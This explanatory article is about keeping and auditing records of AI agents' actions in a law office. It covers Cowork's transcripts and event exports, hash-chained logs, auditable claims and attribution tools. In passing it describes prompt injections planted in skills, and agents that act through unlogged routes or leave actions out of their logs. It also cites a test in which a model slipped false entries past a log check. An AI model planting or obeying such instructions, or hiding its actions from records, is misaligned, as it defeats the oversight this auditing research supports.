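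Checking a rule has three possible outcomes: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the question. If the office requires a lawyer's approval for every email but the log has no approval field, the third outcome applies to every email, however many events the log contains. In the paper's notation, a rule *π* needs a set of fields *F*<sub>π</sub>. If any of those fields is missing from all the relevant entries in the record *L*, the result is undecidable:

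$$\pi(L) = \bot$$

This works only for rules that software can check mechanically. The framework doesn't cover rules that require judgement, such as "Never disclose anything that could identify the client".

Attribution means tracing an action back through everything that contributed to it. The lawyer may have asked for a summary, the assistant may have loaded a downloaded skill, and the skill's instructions may have led to the email. If the log lists only the assistant, the office might change a setting and leave the skill installed.

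All of this depends on the integrity of the record. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log also links them with hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. Each entry *e*<sub>i</sub> stores the hash of the one before it:

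$$\text{prev}_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the highest level adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. A signature doesn't prove that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

### What the tests found

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools they built. The first scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

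These findings are indirect evidence about record-keeping. The researchers reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a project can have an unsafe tool and still have a good log. The total may also include many false alarms. The scanner put only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier, and when the researchers scanned OpenClaw separately, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. They also reviewed earlier research, which is more relevant here, and found that only two of the approaches made tampering with the record detectable.

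There is stronger evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. Aegis, the second tool, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, a task with 300 calls would take about 2.5 seconds longer, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to produce a single response.

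Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had selected, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the program that carried out an action but only part of the chain that led to it. In separate work, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an even smaller overhead, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, for a recorder that doesn't do the checking itself. Neither group's figures suggest that speed or storage is a good reason to go without a record.

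Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can recover without logs. Their third tool slightly changes the probabilities of an agent's words as the agent writes, leaving a statistical signal that someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it traced 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level attribution rate was 21.5 to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

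Such a signal could help identify which of several agents wrote a paragraph, but not who approved an email or which files disappeared. Someone also has to set it up before the agent writes anything. An office with one assistant would gain little from it and should concentrate on keeping proper logs. The researchers have not yet fully audited a working system, and they examined no commercial products.

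### Cowork's records during 2026

Early in the year, Anthropic's Cowork gave employers few usable records. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as archived on March 27, states that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which a company's reviewers use to retrieve records of how staff use Claude, did not include Cowork activity. Conversation histories stayed on users' computers, where administrators couldn't export them. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

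Administrators could already send some information about usage, costs and tools to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. In April, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced that this information would also cover files read or modified, and whether a person approved each action or it ran automatically.

Transcripts came later, when Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the functions for sessions on users' computers to August 11. By November, Anthropic's documentation no longer labelled the Cowork coverage as a beta. But according to Anthropic's *Visibility*, the company captures transcripts of sessions on users' computers only while the Compliance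 API is on, so an office that enables it after an incident won't have a transcript of that incident.

An administrator also has to set up the event export in advance. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector, a server that receives the events. Current versions omit the text of prompts, Claude's responses and tool inputs unless the administrator enables them through a policy on each device. Some older versions include this content by default, so an office should check which version it has.

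With the default settings, the office can see that a tool ran, how long it took, whether it succeeded and how the action was approved, but not which file the tool opened. Every event includes an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so a reviewer can find all the steps that followed one request. According to Anthropic's technical reference, newer versions also record whether the screening model in Auto mode allowed an action, blocked it or failed to reach a decision.

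Even with full content turned on, scheduled tasks in the cloud and sessions that users start on the web or a phone send only basic information. The November version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still warns that the export doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

Exporting events requires a Team or Enterprise plan, and the transcripts require an Enterprise plan. A lawyer with an individual subscription gets neither and has to rely mostly on the conversation history in the app.

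### Local files in the compliance transcript

Anthropic's August announcement mentioned web and connector tool calls but not local files. Anthropic's current documentation, *Retrieve session transcripts*, shows that transcripts also cover local files. In its example, Claude opens a file on the user's computer, and the transcript includes the file's path and text.

Anthropic assembles the transcript from the requests that reach its servers, so local file operations appear only as tool calls and their results. Anthropic warns that the transcript does not show "what occurred on the device". If the assistant runs a script that deletes 300 files, the reviewer sees the command and whatever the script printed. If the script printed nothing, the transcript contains no list of the deleted files.

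The transcript has several gaps that matter to a law office. It replaces images and PDFs with placeholders, so a scanned letter may be missing unless a tool first converted it to text. By default, it also cuts each tool result to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,600 words of English. A reviewer looking for a planted sentence near the end of a contract should request the maximum, about a megabyte. The text of a skill can appear as an ordinary user message, so an instruction hidden in a skill may look like something the lawyer typed.

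Administrators can now run their own security sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine to report what happens there. Anthropic offers this in beta on Mac and Windows, for sessions on the user's computer but not in the cloud. The sensor could fill some of the gaps between what the conversation records and what happens on the computer.

The table compares the transcript of a session on the user's computer with the event export in its default form and with all content turned on.

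| Question | Compliance transcript | Event export, default | Event export, full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the lawyer ask for? | Yes | No, only that there was a prompt | Yes |
| Which file did the assistant open? | Yes, if a tool call or result names it | No, only the connected folder | Yes, if a tool call names it |
| What did the file say? | Text only, up to the size limit | No | No |
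| What did an email say? | Yes, up to the size limit | No | Perhaps in shortened form |
| Did a person approve the action? | No separate entry | Yes | Yes |
| Which files changed on the disk? | Only those in tool calls or results | No | Only those in tool calls |
| Whose Claude account was it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who stores the record? | Anthropic | The office | The office |

An office on the Enterprise plan needs both the transcript, which is the only record of what the assistant read, and the export, which is the only record of the approvals. The Compliance API can't return a deleted cloud session, so the office should export any cloud transcript it may need before the session is deleted.

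### Separate accounts for agents in Windows

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists a traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. Microsoft is building this into Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in a separate session. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) adds that administrators can observe these accounts with their usual event-log tools.

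In June 2026, Microsoft extended the idea with Execution Containers, which let developers isolate agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two forms of isolation. With session isolation, the agent runs under a separate account, and Windows attributes all its activity to that account. With process isolation, the agent's code runs in a restricted process within the user's own environment.

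*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Execution Containers had become generally available by October and that Microsoft planned to add controls for administrators "soon". Those controls apply to process containers. A product can therefore use Microsoft's containers without giving the agent its own account, so the office should ask the supplier which form of container the product uses.

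If the agent has its own account and logging of file access is turned on, Windows can show that the agent, not the lawyer, deleted a contract. If the product doesn't support Microsoft's feature, an ordinary second Windows account offers much the same benefit. The office may already use one to keep the matter folder read-only.

The account doesn't show why the agent acted, and it covers only work on that computer. An email sent through the lawyer's mailbox still carries the lawyer's name, so an assistant that may send internal email should have its own address. Microsoft also says Windows should be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log, but presents this as a design principle rather than a finished feature.

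Anthropic similarly separates identities for scheduled Cowork tasks in the cloud, where the session record lists an agent as the owner and, where known, the person who started the run. The record doesn't include the name of the scheduled task, so an office with several similar tasks may have to work out from the transcript which one ran.

### Private data in the log

A log detailed enough to answer every question in the table would duplicate much of the matter folder. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts. It keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' computers for six years by default, and administrators can't yet delete them through the Compliance API. An organisation can set a different retention period, but should do so before using Cowork, because shortening it later hides older messages from reviewers without changing how long Anthropic stores them.

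Access to the log can also bypass the firm's internal information barriers. A reviewer with a key to the Compliance API can read sessions from across the organisation, including sessions about matters the firm has excluded them from.

Even the default event export contains private information. It always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, and a law office's folder names often contain clients' names. Error messages can also include part of a request. The office can name folders by matter number and set the collector to remove anything else the office doesn't need.

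Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with rules on collecting as little personal data as possible. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but have not established which leaves enough evidence for an audit. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a more specific design. Their main log holds hashes and basic facts, such as the tool's name and the time, while the full contents of each event are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The protection fails if someone obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order.

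The law office can apply the same idea without special software. For a letter already in the matter folder, the log can record the name and hash instead of a full copy. If a clerk later replaces the letter, the hash will no longer match, and the office can search its backups for the version that does. Full copies are worth keeping only for material the office wouldn't otherwise have, such as a web page the assistant read.

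The office could turn on tool details in Cowork's event export and leave prompts and responses off. The export would then identify the files involved and collect less of the lawyer's conversation with the assistant. The tool details may still include confidential text, because the input to an email tool can contain the message itself.

### The minimum list of fields

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran, what changed, what the agent had read, which software versions it used, and who had delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may be private. They record the observable result separately from the agent's interpretation, so a false report of success doesn't replace the evidence.

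Hashes can reveal changes to a log entry, but they can't guarantee that every action is logged. The office should number the steps so gaps are easier to spot, and store the log where the assistant can't edit it. If a product doesn't record hashes, a dated copy of the matter folder from before each task can serve the same purpose.

The list below adapts the eight fields for the law office, using an email to a colleague as the example. Each blocked, refused or repeated attempt needs its own entry. The office can test its setup by running the task with dummy documents and trying to fill in every field from the records alone.

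| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time and order | 14:32:08, step 41, following the lawyer's second request |
| Person and agent | The lawyer's name and the assistant's own account |
| Software | Versions of the model and harness, and any add-ons loaded |
| Request | The lawyer's instruction, or a reference to where it is stored |
| Sources read | Name and hash of each document opened so far |
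| Proposed action | Send an email, with the recipient, subject and attachments |
| Rule and outcome | Internal email requires approval, so the harness asked |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and what the approval prompt showed |
| What ran | The exact details that the harness sent to the email tool |
| Result | The mail server's confirmation or error message |
| Integrity | The hash of the previous entry |

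## Checking a claim about what the automation did

A good log lets the law office explain what happened to one misdirected memo, but the client will probably want a broader assurance. The office may reply that "a person approves every external email", but nobody can check that claim as worded. It doesn't specify a period, so a reader can't tell which emails it covers. It doesn't define approval, which could mean reading the whole message, clicking a button in a chat window or agreeing to a batch of letters in the morning. It also doesn't identify the records to check, so two honest people could look at different logs and reach opposite conclusions.

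### Rewriting the statement

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and a rule for reaching a verdict. All four must be set before anyone looks at the evidence, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records. Zhao adapts this from professional assurance work, where, before accepting a job, a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

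Zhao's worked example uses an invented firm much like the law office, except that its agent is allowed to email documents to outsiders. The firm also has two systems that a small office may lack. An authorisation server issues permissions, called grants, and logs who approved each one. A mail gateway handles every external email and logs each delivery, along with a hash of any attachment. With these systems, the firm's statement becomes the following claim.

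| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before an email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names its recipient and the hash of its attachment |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log (the agent), the grant log (the authorisation server) and the delivery log (the mail gateway) |
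| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one violation; supported if they cover every such email and each one complied; otherwise undecidable |

The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a whole memo into the body of a message without violating P-7. One grant can also list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch. Showing clients the table lets them object to either point, which they wouldn't know about from the original statement alone.

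### The March claim in five states of evidence

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, and it lets the agent email any address, although the agent's work involves only one outside counsel. The firm may want to restrict which addresses the agent can email, but the configuration contains no record of emails, so the auditor can't determine from it whether the March claim is true.

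Next, the auditor looks at an email from 4 March and finds three records that agree. The agent's log lists a grant. The authorisation server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved it at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway's log shows a delivery to that recipient at 10:02:15, with a matching hash that the gateway calculated itself. This email complied with P-7. To support the March claim, the auditor still has to match all the other deliveries in the same way.

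On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window under Alvarez's account but no grant, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, the email contradicts the March claim, whatever the other records contain. Alvarez may still have wanted to send the email, and a person may well have approved it in the everyday sense, so the firm's original statement could be true even if the email contradicts the rewritten claim. The policy therefore has to define approval in advance.

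For another email, the agent's log contains no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. Someone may have approved a grant that no surviving record shows, so the verdict is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

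In the last state, the agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the fourth email, but nobody has shown that the agent sent it, so this case too is undecidable. The firm could prevent this ambiguity by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

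None of these states supports the March claim. Without the press email, the claim would stay undecidable until the auditor had matched every delivery to a grant. Zhao made up the records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real audits, so nobody knows how often auditors who use it would reach the right verdict.

### What agents add to an ordinary audit

Auditors routinely compare a company's books with outside records. Zhao argues that agents make three parts of this work harder and states a condition for each.

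Checking a claim about what an automation did requires a record that the agent doesn't write, or something else that rules out unrecorded actions. By default, there is no independent record to compare with the agent's log. Where one exists, such as a record of email deliveries, the auditor should check each against the other. A delivery missing from the agent's log suggests an omission, and a logged email with no matching delivery suggests that the email never went out.

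Approval must also be tied to the details that determine an action's effect, which under P-7 are the exact recipient and attachment. Otherwise an approval for one letter could pass as approval for another. A grant for a defined batch meets this condition, so the firm doesn't have to interrupt people for every email. Many companies have one person approve a payment and another make it, but agents often record their own approvals. Cowork's event export, for example, includes how each action was approved, but the software that runs the assistant writes that entry. The entry is evidence of a click, like the confirmation on 6 March, and neither a click nor a grant shows what the person understood.

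Finally, the auditor must test separately whether the log is complete and whether anyone has tampered with it. Zhao proves that tamper protection alone can't support a claim. Suppose the agent sent emails *a* and *b* in March, both with valid grants, and its log lists both. If the agent had also sent *c* without a grant and left it out, the log would be identical, including its signature and hashes, because they cover only the recorded entries. An auditor who reads only this log can't tell whether every email sent in March had a valid grant, so the only safe verdict on that claim is "undecidable".

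The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. Under these assumptions, it shows that the conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. For example, the gateway's log supports the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway.

### Omissions in real logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same problem on working software. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

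Harnesses also lose entries without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing tool calls the model had made, with no sign of a gap. Dai and colleagues found only 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

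Reading a log closely doesn't reliably show whether someone has altered it. Researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records, then asked AI models and panels of three people whether the records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. The panels flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

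Comparing the log with a second record, kept outside the harness's control, worked much better. The second record covered the traffic between harness and model, the programs that started and the files that changed. In a test with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A model that knew the rules then tried to add false entries, and got 35 past the check by reusing genuine sentences before the researchers fixed the rule. The tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may differ for long office sessions, but a second record is needed whatever the type of work.

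### Without a gateway or an authorisation server

A home user can easily apply part of the method by writing down the policy, period and decision rule, but often lacks an independent record to check the claim against. How much the user can check also depends on the claim.

| Claim | Record the agent doesn't write | What the user can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "It sent only emails that I approved" | The mail provider's sent folder and the recipients' copies | That a particular email went out, but not that there were no others or that the user approved it |
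| "It changed nothing in this folder except the summary" | A backup that the agent can't reach | Whether the files differ now, if nobody else has edited the folder |
| "It never opened my tax return" | Usually none | Nothing, unless the agent had its own account on the computer and file logging was on |
| "It can't send email" | The mail provider's list of connected programs and their permissions | What the agent can do today, but not what it could do last month |

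The sent folder is a weak replacement for a gateway. An agent with full access to the mailbox may be able to delete messages from the folder, and if the agent and the user share an account, the folder doesn't show which of them sent an email. Whether the user approved an email is even harder to check, because the only evidence is usually in the assistant's own app. A user who is certain they never approved an email usually can't prove it to anyone else.

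The company that runs the model may hold a better record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their own log exactly. Someone who runs an open-source harness on a commercial model may be able to do the same. An individual Cowork subscriber can't, because Anthropic offers its compliance transcripts only to Enterprise customers. The record exists, but it doesn't meet Zhao's requirement that the auditor can obtain it. Anthropic's copy could help settle a dispute between a user and the recipient of an email, but it would be less convincing in a dispute with Anthropic, which supplies both the model and the harness in Cowork.

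If the assistant has no access to the mailbox, including through the browser or screen, the approval claim is unnecessary because there are no agent emails to account for. For files, a dated copy of the folder made before each task is enough to check the second claim in the table.

### Tracing an action to the text that prompted it

Even a complete record may not show why the assistant chose an action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes as input an action, everything the agent had seen before it, and a question in ordinary language. It returns the passage where the answer originated and the steps that connect that passage to the action. The result depends on the question because one action can have several sources. If the assistant emailed a memo to the wrong person, the instruction to send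 it may have come from a planted sentence and the address from an old letter.

The system doesn't need access to the agent's own model. Three small, openly available models read the history and compare what the agent did with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as proceeding without that address. The system then scores each word or part of a word, *i*:

$$w_i = a_i \exp(R_i/\tau)$$

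Here *a*<sub>i</sub> measures how sensitive the small model's choice between the two actions is to that word, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the word's similarity to the question, and *τ* sets the balance between *a*<sub>i</sub> and *R*<sub>i</sub>. The system combines these scores to rank the steps in the history. If the three models put the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise a fourth model chooses among their top candidates.

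Liu and colleagues tested the system on 1,041 questions and compared it with asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly. The table shows how often each found the right source.

| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What led to this unsafe action, such as a planted instruction? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Which rule governed this action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
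| Where did this detail come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The first row is encouraging for anyone investigating a suspected prompt injection, but it doesn't show that the system can detect attacks, because the questions start from an action already known to be unsafe. The last type of question matters just as much to the law office, which would need to know where a wrong address came from. In 73% of its errors on these questions, the system picked a later mention of the detail instead of the first. For an exact value such as an email address, an ordinary text search of the record, sorted by time, may be more reliable.

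All the test histories came from simulated tasks, and each question had only one accepted source. Reviewers thought about 18% of the full set of questions had another plausible answer, although leaving those out didn't change which system did best overall. The method also searches only the visible history, so if the harness dropped an entry or the transcript cut off the end of a letter, the system will choose from what remains.

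Liu and colleagues don't claim to identify what caused the agent's model to act, or who is to blame. The office should treat the result as a suggestion of where to look, then read the passage in the original letter. It should be equally cautious about a model's assessment of its own evidence. In tests by Dai and colleagues, models overstated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

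### Who answers for the outcome

Finding the sentence that misled the assistant doesn't settle who is responsible for the email. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. These include messages sent, purchases, data accessed or changed, scheduled tasks and actions through screen control. There is no exception for actions prompted by a hidden instruction. This is Anthropic's position in a help article, but whether a client can claim compensation from the office, or the office from Anthropic, depends on their contracts and the applicable law. If the verdict is "undecidable", the office may therefore have to answer for an email without being able to show whether anyone approved it.

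Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

The EU's AI Act will impose some duties of this kind, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", as Zhao quotes it. Article 14 requires their overseers to be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

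These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment and the administration of justice. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

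The law office's assistant would probably not be covered even then. Annex III includes systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems intended for the parties and their lawyers, because these people don't act on a court's behalf. A system intended for a court, for similar work by an arbitration body, or for screening job applicants could be covered, so an office should check again before buying an assistant for a different purpose.

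Under the draft guidelines, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and adding a human approval step doesn't change it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines won't be binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

A high-risk classification wouldn't settle the firm's claim about its emails either. Zhao notes that Article 12 requires logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A client who wants to check a claim about external emails should ask for a contract that specifies both and gives the client the right to see the records.
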